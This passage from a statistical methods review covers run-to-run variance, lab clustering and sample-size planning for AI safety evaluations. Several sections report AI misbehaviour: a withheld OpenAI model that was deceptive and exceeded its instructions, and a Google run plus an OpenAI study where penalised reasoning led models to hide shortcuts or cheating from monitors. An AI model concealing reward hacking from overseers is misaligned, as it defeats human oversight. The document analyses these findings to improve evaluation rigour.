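One likely reason for the difference is that the fine-tuning seed controls more in BERT. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task normally adds an output layer with random starting weights, so a new seed changes both those weights and the order of the examples. In Chang and colleagues' models, it changes only the order. Fine-tuning on RTE is also known to be unstable. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 6.1 points on RTE, compared with 0.5 on SST-2 and 0.2 on MNLI. RTE has only 277 test examples,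 but the noise from sampling them could explain at most about a fifth of the variance between runs.

Another reason is that BERT's fine-tuning directly teaches the task in the test, so pretraining has little left to affect. On SST-2 and MNLI, the scores varied about as much as they would if every run were equally accurate overall and differed only in which examples it got wrong. The pretraining seed's 38% is therefore a share of a very small variance. Jailbreak prompts are further from the training data, and Chang and colleagues removed any that overlapped with it, so a model's response depends more on how it generalises. Consistent with this, models from different runs of one recipe agreed more on plain harmful requests than on jailbreak prompts, with correlations of 0.890 and 0.811. But the ICC for average failure rates was also higher on plain requests, at 0.76 compared with 0.63, which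 does not fit this explanation.

Results for social bias fit the explanation better. Chang and colleagues note that measures of bias in BERT models shift with the pretraining seed. They cite, among others, Sellam and colleagues, who examined gender bias in how models link pronouns to people. Fine-tuning on an ordinary language task rewards correct answers but doesn't specify how the model should treat men and women when a sentence is ambiguous. A team that repeats only the fine-tuning could therefore use the same models to get a realistic error bar for accuracy and one that is much too narrow for bias.

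## Whether results cluster by lab

A safety score for one Gemini model is evidence about Google only if Google's models resemble each other more than they resemble other companies' models. A lab ICC would measure that resemblance. With one benchmark score per model, it is

lab ICC = *V*(lab) / [*V*(lab) + *V*(model)]

where *V*(model) is the variance between models from the same lab. At a lab ICC of 0.9, a lab's current model would be a good guide to its next one, and at 0.1 it would be almost no guide.

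Developers don't release repeated training runs of their frontier models, so *V*(model) combines the effects of the recipe and the run. This doesn't bias the estimated lab effect if every model has its own pretraining run. But if a lab builds two models on the same pretrained weights, the peculiarities of that run make them more alike, and the analysis counts that similarity as a lab effect. The bias could be large, since sharing a pretraining run made Chang and colleagues' small models much more alike than sharing a recipe did.

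The small number of labs is a bigger obstacle. If the true lab ICC were 0.3, a study with three models per lab would need about 43 labs to estimate it to within 0.2, but no study in this section covers more than 14 labs.

Labs also offer models of different sizes, ages and prices. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 15 clearly harmful biology requests, five times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the time and its Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 45%. A tester who included only one of these two models would get a very different picture of Google depending on which one they chose.

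### Early evidence of clustering

In *Libra-Leaderboard*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) scored 26 models from 14 organisations on tasks drawn from 57 safety datasets. Across tasks, the results of models from the same organisation correlated more highly than those of models from different organisations. They assumed that one organisation's models share similar training data and differ mainly in size, and suggested that safety may therefore depend more on the data than on anything else.

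The correlations are evidence of clustering, but they reflect which tasks a model does relatively well on, not its average performance. Two models from one lab could be highly correlated and still have very different failure rates. Models from one organisation also share training methods and staff, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Models built for the same two languages, such as GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen, also tended to cluster together even though they came from different developers.

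### The first version of Bosnjakovic's audit

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, set out to measure clustering by lab directly. Each test item is a short passage with a blank, which the model fills by choosing one of five options, scored from 1 to 5 along a behavioural scale. One scale measures how far a model defers to a person's authority, and another measures false balance, the habit of giving weak and strong evidence equal weight. The paper has two versions, which support different conclusions.

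The February 2026 version fitted a multilevel model with random effects for provider and item. Provider ICCs ranged from 0.005 to 0.040. Bosnjakovic described them as a persistent "lab signal", reported significant differences between providers on seven of nine scales, and advised developers to combine models from different labs so that one lab's biases would not build up.

These are response-level ICCs, so even small values can matter when each lab contributes many answers. Suppose each lab has three models that each answer 175 items, for 525 answers in all. At an ICC of 0.027, the design effect is 1 + 524 × 0.027, or about 15, so the 525 answers provide as much information about the lab as about 35 independent ones.

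The more serious problem is that the analysis had no term for the model. If a lab has *k* models, the variance of its average score is

*V*(lab) + *V*(model)/*k* + noise from items and responses

Without a model term, the software can't separate the first two parts, so it reports their sum as the variance between labs. With three models per lab, that sum includes about a third of the variance between models. If labs made no difference and individual models accounted for 8% of the variance in single answers, the analysis would still give an average lab ICC of about 0.027. With six labs, an *F* test for lab differences that ignored the models would be significant about 98% of the time.

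Bosnjakovic also reversed the false-balance scale, so that 1 became 5, and found that the provider ICC barely changed, from about 0.010 to 0.009. He took this as support for a stable lab signal. The result suggests that the wording of the scale didn't create the differences. But a single model with an unusual score would also have the mirror-image score on the reversed scale, so the check can't distinguish lab differences from model differences. The February results support only the claim that these particular groups of models gave different answers on average.

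### The revised version

The revised version covers 18 scales and 18 models from six labs, and omits the ICC analysis. Bosnjakovic instead compares the labs in pairs, and counts a difference as meaningful if it is statistically significant and its effect size *d* is at least 0.2. Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of single answers. Of 230 pairwise comparisons, 79 met both criteria.

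The significance tests pool hundreds of answers from three or four models per lab, and Bosnjakovic warns that their *p*-values are "optimistic" for this reason. He relies on the effect-size threshold instead, but differences between models can also push pairs past that threshold. Suppose again that labs have no effect, and that differences between individual models alone produce an apparent lab ICC of 0.027. With 525 answers per lab, about 40% of pairs would still reach a *d* of 0.2, compared with the 34% that actually did.

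The main result is now that the labs rank in a similar order on different scales. Bosnjakovic measures this with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. On the 14 scales where one end is a clear failing, *W* was 0.527 for the five labs with complete data (*p* = 0.000006). Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the failing on 13 of these scales, and Meta had the highest on 10. On three opinion scales with no correct answer, *W* was 0.289 and not significant. This is weak evidence that labs have no consistent leanings, because *W* would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant with three rankings of five labs.

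One small model has a large influence on Meta's position.

| Model | Deference to authority | False balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.73 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.89 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.69 | 1.34 |

Meta's average score for false balance is 0.25 points higher (worse) than Anthropic's. If we treat each model as one observation, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about ±1.2 points. Without Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's average would be slightly better than Anthropic's. Bosnjakovic keeps this small model in the analysis because companies use such models for cheap, routine work, but reports that dropping it would move Meta from fifth place to third on two scales. Meta would remain last on three others.

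The rank agreement remains when Meta is excluded. Recalculating *W* from the published ranks of the other four labs gives 0.42, with a *p*-value of about 0.0005. False balance counts twice, once in each direction, but this has little effect, since dropping one of the two lowers the five-lab *W* only to 0.51.

A bigger problem is that the same models produce all 14 rankings. A model that does badly on everything lowers its lab's rank on every scale, even if the lab's other models are excellent. The *p*-value for *W* assumes the scales are independent, so it can't rule this out. A better test would shuffle the models among the labs at random, keeping each model's scores together, and count how often the resulting rankings agree as strongly as the real ones.

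The revised paper provides enough information for a rough estimate of the missing lab ICC. On most scales, the standard deviation between lab averages is close to the typical standard deviation between models within a lab. The ratio of the first to the second ranges from 0.84 to 2.09. If labs had no effect, it would still be about 0.6, because averages of three models vary by chance. The table converts the ratios into ICCs for model averages, assuming six labs with three models each and equal variation within every lab.

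| Scale | Ratio | Lab ICC | *p*-value for lab differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| False balance (lowest ratio) | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Typical scale | about 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Moral sycophancy (highest ratio) | 2.09 | 0.8 | below 0.001 |

Labs therefore probably differ in moral sycophancy, even allowing for its being the most extreme of 18 scales. The evidence is much weaker on a typical scale, where the exact 95% interval for the ICC runs from below zero to 0.83.

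A lab can also look worse simply because a study tested its older models. Bosnjakovic compared successive generations within four labs, and the later generation had less of the failing in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The revised version supports a consistent ordering of the models tested from five labs, but doesn't establish what caused it. Bosnjakovic calls a lab's place in that ordering "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement" of the specific model. He also withdraws the advice to combine models from different labs, because other researchers had found that a chain of different models still amplified bias.

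### One lab against the rest

Weidener and colleagues found a much larger difference between Anthropic and the other labs. In their main test, they gave the same 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The proteins ranged from ordinary human ones to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After adjustment for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest.

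The first 95% interval for that odds ratio, 14.6 to 30.3, comes from standard errors clustered by prompt. This is the wrong level for comparing labs, because every model received every prompt and the lab varies only between models. Weidener and colleagues recognised this and repeated the analysis with clustering by model, which widened the interval to between 5.7 and 77.6. The variance of the log odds ratio is about 13 times as large. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because only 4 of the 18 models in this regression are Anthropic's and cluster-robust errors are unreliable when one group has so few clusters.

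In arguing for clustering by prompt, they report an ICC for prompts of 0.022, which doesn't match their own variance estimate. They put the variance between prompts at 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which by the usual formula gives an ICC of 0.405/(0.405 + 3.29), or about 0.11. Converting to the probability scale at the overall refusal rate of 30% still gives about 0.09, so a difference of scale doesn't explain the gap. The discrepancy has little effect on the comparison between labs, because prompt difficulty mostly cancels there. The variance between models matters far more. In a further analysis with random effects for both models and prompts, the variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, which implies ICCs of about 0.39 and 0.12.

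Anthropic's models differ clearly from the others even when each model is treated as a single observation. Anthropic's four models had the second- to fifth-highest refusal rates of the 19, and four models picked at random would rank that high only about 0.3% of the time.

It is harder to say how much results cluster by lab in general. Applying the one-way formula to the 19 overall refusal rates gives a lab ICC of about 0.85. But nine of the 13 labs have only one model, so the estimate of variation within labs comes entirely from the other four. Anthropic's models are close together, at 75% to 91%, while OpenAI's two are 45 points apart (66% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GPT-5.4 Mini). Without Anthropic, the ICC falls to about 0.59 and the differences between labs are no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.2).

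The cause of Anthropic's high refusal rate is also uncertain. Weidener and colleagues connect it to the company's published approach to alignment, and they say the other providers they tested have published no counterpart. A test of that approach therefore includes only one lab that uses it, no matter how many of the lab's models are tested. Kimi K2.6 also refused even more often without that approach.

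The refusals also don't necessarily come from the models. The judges gave the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. On the 15 clearly harmful requests, a content filter produced all of Anthropic's refusals. One filter in front of four models would make them look alike however each was trained. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret the odds ratio as the effect of using Anthropic's service, including any filters. A lab ICC calculated from such data can help a customer choose a service, but it can't show that the lab's training methods make its models similar.

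### Lab as a fixed or random effect

Most questions about labs concern particular companies, and in those questions the lab should be a fixed effect. The analyst must decide separately how to treat the models.

| Claim | Lab | Model | What limits precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic models tested refuse more than the OpenAI models tested | Fixed | Fixed | Prompts and responses |
| Anthropic's next model will probably refuse more than OpenAI's | Fixed | Random | Models per lab |
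| Labs in general differ in how often their models refuse | Random | Random | Number of labs |

Bosnjakovic takes the approach in the first row and says his results generalise to similar items but not to unseen models. Within that scope, differences between a lab's models are part of the result rather than noise, so the warning about optimistic *p*-values applies mainly to broader claims about the labs.

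The second row is what most people mean by a lab's safety record. Six labs with three models each give 12 degrees of freedom for estimating the variance within labs, if that variance is similar in every lab. Two labs' averages would then have to differ by about 1.8 times the standard deviation between models to be significantly different. Meta's models vary far more than Anthropic's on some of Bosnjakovic's scales, so each lab may need its own variance estimate, which would have only two degrees of freedom. The analysis should also adjust for the models' size and release date, but this is impossible if one lab supplies only large, new models and another only small, old ones.

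A random effect is appropriate when the labs in a study represent a larger group of labs. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked one model from each of seven companies to rate 1,946 corporate earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 33.4% of the variance in ratings came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others. These differences don't affect the ranking of calls when the same seven models rate them all, and the models' average rating had a reliability of 0.84 for that purpose. The differences matter if another researcher might use other companies' models and compare the absolute scores. Treating the seven models as a sample from a larger population lowered the reliability to 0.72.

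Boustanifar and Mansouri call the 33.4% the provider component. Because they tested only one model per company, it combines the effects of the company, the model and the training run. A second model from the same company might have scored quite differently. But they chose a low-cost model from every company, which makes the seven more comparable than a mix of flagship and budget models would be.

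The choice between fixed and random effects matters less when the comparison takes place within each model. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had produced from words the user had supplied, under several conversation formats. They entered the models as fixed effects, then refitted the analysis with random effects, and their main conclusions held. Every model was tested in every format, so differences in the models' overall accuracy cancelled out in both analyses. The random effects allowed only overall accuracy to vary between models, so the refit doesn't show that the formats would have the same effect on other models. A comparison between labs can't cancel out differences between models, because each model belongs to only one lab.

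## How many runs to train, and what a single run can show

A team needs only one training run to support a claim about the model from that run. It needs several to support a claim that a training method makes models safer, because that claim also covers models that nobody has trained yet.

### Claims about one checkpoint

A decision to release a model concerns a single set of weights. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its actions (Kanchwala,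 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Variation between training runs doesn't add error to that decision, because OpenAI was about to release this particular checkpoint, even if another run of the same recipe might have passed. The company could still have misjudged the checkpoint because it used too few test scenarios, the responses varied randomly, the judge was unreliable or the tests didn't resemble real use. It can reduce all these errors by testing the same weights more thoroughly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the decision but objects to a private company making it. A regulator would need the same kind of evidence about the same checkpoint.

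The test results are much weaker evidence about OpenAI's training methods. GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor are one checkpoint each, and they may differ both in their training recipes and in the random variation of their runs. Comparing them can't show whether a change in the recipe made the newer model more deceptive.

A developer whose model fails a safety test can also retrain with the same recipe several times and keep the model that scores best, but that score will make the model look safer than it is. Suppose the developer trains five models like those in the five-run example, tests each on its own 440 harmful prompts, and keeps the one that complies least. On average, that model's score will be about 4.1 points better than the recipe's average, but its true compliance rate will be only about 2.7 points better. The second figure divided by the first is the score-level ICC of 0.67.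 The remaining third of the apparent advantage comes from chance in the prompts and responses, so the developer should test the chosen model again on new prompts.

Nor does a pass carry over to a retrained model, whose true compliance rate may differ by several points.

### Claims about a recipe

If a team trains *R* models from one recipe and collects *N* responses from each, the variance of the recipe's average score is

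variance of the average = *V*(run)/*R* + *V*(within)/(*R* × *N*)

More prompts reduce only the second term. In the five-run example with separate prompts, *V*(run) is 0.00082 and *V*(within) is 0.175, so one run with 440 prompts estimates the recipe's average with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Ten times as many prompts would lower this to 2.9 points, and even unlimited prompts would barely lower it further. Five runs with 440 prompts each would lower the standard deviation to 1.6 points.

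If one training run costs as much as *c* responses, a team gets the most precision for its money by collecting √(*c* × *V*(within)/*V*(run)) responses from each run. In the example, if a run costs as much as 10,000 responses, that is about 1,460 responses per run. Money for more responses than that is better spent on another run.

Now suppose that an intervention truly lowers compliance by Δ points, and a team compares one model trained with it and one trained without it. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a single run's score, here 3.5 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, or 4.9 points, so

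chance that the comparison points the wrong way = Φ(−Δ / (√2 × *σ*))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a true gap of 3 points, the chance is about 27%, and for 5 points it is about 16%. Chang and colleagues' single-model comparisons of pretraining datasets went the wrong way at a similar rate, 23.4%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% false-positive rate, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

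*R* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

For 5 points, the formula gives 7.7, so the team needs 8 runs per arm, or 6 with ten times as many prompts. The formula treats *σ* as known. A *t*-test has to estimate *σ*, so it needs about one more run per arm, which the table includes.

| True gap | Chance that two single runs reverse it | Runs per arm, 440 prompts | Runs per arm, 4,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
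| 2 points | 34% | 49 | 35 |
| 3 points | 27% | 23 | 17 |
| 5 points | 16% | 9 | 7 |
| 10 points | 2% | 4 | 3 |

The last column assumes that each run gets its own prompts. When all runs answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty already cancel out, and using ten times as many prompts reduces the number of runs needed per arm by at most one for a 5-point gap.

Krishnamachari recommends 10 seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable. In the example, 10 runs per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.6 points, which is reasonable for many safety interventions. But the number of runs needed depends on the claim, because detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

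*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did not have the resources for the number of runs its comparisons needed. Its three repeats of one recipe for Greek-language reasoning scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much variation, 90% power would require about 11 seeds per arm to detect the paper's largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

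One run would have been enough for another of its findings. The base models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 traces, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did with all three seeds. That difference is far larger than any plausible variation between these runs. But runs that agree on one outcome can differ on another. The same three models failed to give their answer in the requested format 10%, 41% and 3% of the time.

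Detecting rare behaviours takes far more runs. If one run in 20 produces a model with a dangerous behaviour, a team would have to train 59 models for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Claims that safety did not get worse

Papers about making models faster or more capable often claim that safety did not suffer, citing a difference that is not statistically significant. This is very weak evidence when there are few runs. With two runs per arm and the example's variances, a *t*-test would miss a true 5-point drop in safety 86% of the time.

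An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that a new method makes no practical difference. Before the experiment, the team chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would affect a practical decision. It then uses two one-sided tests, one of whether the new method is worse than the old one by at least the margin and one of whether it is better by at least the margin. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the team can call the methods equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

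Knopov and Shvai applied the test to an earlier experiment by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar pictures, with two runs of each. The outcome was the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. The averages differed by 0.0056, within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval extended beyond the margin in both directions, from −0.032 to 0.043.

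With two runs per method, the experiment had about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence even if the methods were identical, according to simulations based on its variances. The team would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, it would have needed about 42, because that difference is closer to the edge of the equivalence margin than zero is.

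They found the same pattern in real data on small image classifiers. With ten pairs of runs, they could certify that two optimisers gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other, and they could certify the same for two activation functions. They then tried every possible subset of two pairs, and only 4% of the subsets for the optimisers and 2% for the activation functions led to the same conclusion.

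With the five-run example's variances, a team would need about 10 runs per arm to show equivalence within 5 points and about 25 to show it within 3 points, assuming the method truly has no effect. A safety team usually doesn't mind if the new method is safer, so it can drop one of the two tests. The remaining test, called a non-inferiority test, needs 7 runs per arm for a 5-point margin.

The margin has to depend on how serious the harm is. A 5-point rise in compliance may not matter for mildly rude requests, but would be unacceptable for help with biological weapons, where the baseline rate may be below 1%. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could set one wide enough to cover almost any difference.

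Knopov and Shvai also warn that rare failed runs can make an equivalence test too lenient, because a small experiment will often include none of them. The remaining scores will be close together, and a method can pass the test even though its true average is outside the margin.

### Planning from a pilot

All of these formulas need a value for *σ*, which is uncertain because it usually comes from only a few earlier runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If run scores are normally distributed, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. The number of seeds needed per arm for the largest effect, estimated at 11, could therefore be as low as 3 or as high as 400.

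Larger pilots also tend to underestimate how many runs are needed. Knopov and Shvai tested this with their 1,000 image classifiers from one recipe. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated how many runs the equivalence test needed for 80% power, and drew that many new runs. Because both "methods" were the same recipe, the right answer was always equivalence. The test found equivalence only 66% of the time with a margin of 1.73 points and 60% with a margin of 1 point. About two thirds of the pilots had produced estimates that were too low.

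This is partly because sample variances have a skewed distribution, so a few pilots greatly overestimate the variance and more than half underestimate it. These classifiers also occasionally had very poor runs, and a pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%.

A team can compensate by planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. Using the 80% upper limit raised the success rates to 80% and 78%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. If the five runs in our example were a team's only pilot, this rule would multiply the estimated variance by 2.4, and the team would plan about 20 runs per arm instead of 9 to detect a 5-point gap. Knopov and Shvai suggest leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the data.

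A pilot that leaves out a random stage of training can be even more misleading. Suppose a team compares two pretraining datasets by pretraining one model on each, then repeats safety training ten times from each model with different seeds. In Chang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the failure rate is about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between safety-training seeds. The team would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points for each dataset's average from the ten repeats. The correct standard error is 2.8 points, because all ten safety-trained models for a dataset share one pretraining run.

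If the two methods differ only in their safety training, both arms can start from the same pretrained model, and the ten repeats support a claim about safety training on that model.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Nobody will pretrain a frontier model nine times per arm to test one intervention. The cheaper options differ greatly in how well they work.

Repeating only the stage of training that takes little compute is usually the best choice, as long as the claim is limited to that stage. Chang and colleagues could have repeated the safety training about 25 times with the compute needed for one pretraining run. A team can broaden the claim by testing the intervention on several public base models, although the error bar will be wider because it includes differences due to pretraining.

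Several interventions can be tested with the same runs. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model, such as a different optimiser. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible on-off combinations with two seeds each, giving 32 main runs. The combinations were balanced so that each change was on in half of the runs and off in the other half, which let every run contribute to all five comparisons.

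With a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs, this design would estimate the effect of each of five interventions to within 2.6 points. A conventional experiment with 30 runs, five for each intervention and five for a shared baseline, would estimate each effect to within 4.6 points.

The saving depends on four-way interactions being small. Because half of the combinations are missing, the estimated effect of each change also includes any interaction among the other four, and more seeds can't separate the two. Sengupta also pooled the variation between seeds across configurations, which works only if seeds vary about equally in each one. The study measured prediction loss, which probably varies less between runs than safety behaviour does.

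Repeating each combination was still worthwhile. With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, using a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. The estimate was nearly six times too large because many of the effects were not zero. Three of the five changes could be distinguished from the noise with one seed, and a fourth could after the second seed.

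Borrowing a variance from smaller models is riskier. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, the larger one had nearly three times the standard deviation of the smaller. A team that planned from the smaller model would have trained about an eighth of the runs it needed. Borrowing from another benchmark can be even worse. For one BERT recipe, Knopov and Shvai calculate that showing two methods are equivalent to within one point would take about five runs per method on film reviews and 636 on RTE. A borrowed variance is useful for a first plan or a rough error bar, but a paper that uses one should name its source and show how the conclusion would change if the true standard deviation were two or three times as large.

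Training logs can in principle explain some of the differences between runs. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained 450 image classifiers, 50 for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. Huang recorded each run's loss on held-out data a third of the way through training, estimated how well that loss predicted final accuracy, and subtracted the predictable part of the variation. Huang made this adjustment separately for each architecture, because a difference in early loss between two methods may be part of the effect being studied.

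With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed eight of nine confidence intervals by 2% to 9%. The largest gain was equivalent to adding only about ten runs to the 50. With ten runs per model, all nine intervals became wider, by up to 12%, because estimating the relationship added more noise than the adjustment removed. Searching the logs for the statistic that best predicted accuracy also increased the variance in six of the nine combinations. With only five runs, a log statistic would need a correlation of more than about 0.5 with the safety score for the adjustment to help.

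Using the same seed numbers in both arms takes no extra effort, but it doesn't seem to help. In Knopov's experiment with two runs per method, scores on individual pictures correlated at 0.878 between models with the same seed and 0.876 between models with different seeds. Among the ten pairs of image classifiers, the correlation between accuracies within a pair was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. If that correlation were real, the comparison of optimisers would need 36 runs with pairing and 28 without.

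Pairing runs that start from the same pretrained weights works better than pairing runs by seed. Knopov and Shvai fine-tuned the same 25 pretrained BERT models at two learning rates, and across the models, accuracies on the film reviews at the two rates had a correlation of 0.48. A correlation of that size roughly halves the variance of the difference in accuracy, and therefore the number of runs needed.

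A team that can train only one run per arm should report the result as *n* = 1, so that readers can compare the gap between arms with the variation between runs in similar experiments. Two single runs have to differ by about 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or 3.9 times if that standard deviation is estimated from five runs. A smaller gap still has some value, because other researchers can combine it with later runs.

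### One accidental run at Google

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

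One run is enough to warn developers that they may see fewer shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning while more of its shortcuts go unmentioned. In this run, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have overstated the improvement. Later runs could show that this outcome is rare, but not that it never happens. The run provides almost no information about how often to expect it, since one occurrence in one run is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

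It is harder to say that the penalty caused the change. If the 11.2% comes from a single comparable run without the penalty, the 25-point gap is a difference between only two runs. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the standard deviation between runs were below about 9 points, and compliance with harmful requests has usually varied by only 2 to 4 points in repeated-run studies. But some learned behaviours vary far more, and hidden shortcuts might too. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, models trained with the same recipe claimed to be Hitler in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses to the same trigger.

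The accident also differs from a planned experiment in that a company that trains many models is more likely to investigate and describe a run with a striking result. The size of the effect may therefore be exaggerated.

A result from OpenAI makes a causal explanation more plausible. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues there reported that when they deliberately penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. This independent result, from another company and a different model, supports the general claim better than a second run at Google would.

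If 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, the three published figures imply that unmentioned shortcuts rose by about 77%, not threefold, and that the total number fell by nearly half. The penalty would then have reduced shortcuts overall while making the remaining ones harder to detect.

Google's policy doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. Developers who rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour have good reason not to penalise that reasoning if there is even a modest chance that doing so would make it misleading. But showing that such penalties typically triple the hidden share would require several runs with the penalty and several without it.

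### A reporting checklist

Krishnamachari lists ten minimum requirements for experiments in computing, including a falsifiable hypothesis, a defined unit of analysis, several independent runs and effect sizes with 95% intervals. A paper on AI safety should also report the following:

1. Whether the claim is about one checkpoint, a recipe applied to a particular base model, or a recipe in general.
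2. The number of training runs in each arm, which random stages changed between them, and how the team chose the checkpoint from each run.
3. The score of every run, including failed runs and the reason for leaving any out.
4. The number of prompts and of responses to each, whether all runs shared the prompts, and which judge labelled the responses.
5. The standard deviation between runs in percentage points, with an interval.
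6. Any ICC with its groups, its denominator and whether it is response-level or score-level.
7. The difference between arms, with an error bar that treats the run as the unit if the claim is about a recipe.
8. For a claim of no loss of safety, the margin, when the team chose it, and the confidence interval beside it.
9. If there was one run per arm, the label *n* = 1 and the source of any borrowed variance.
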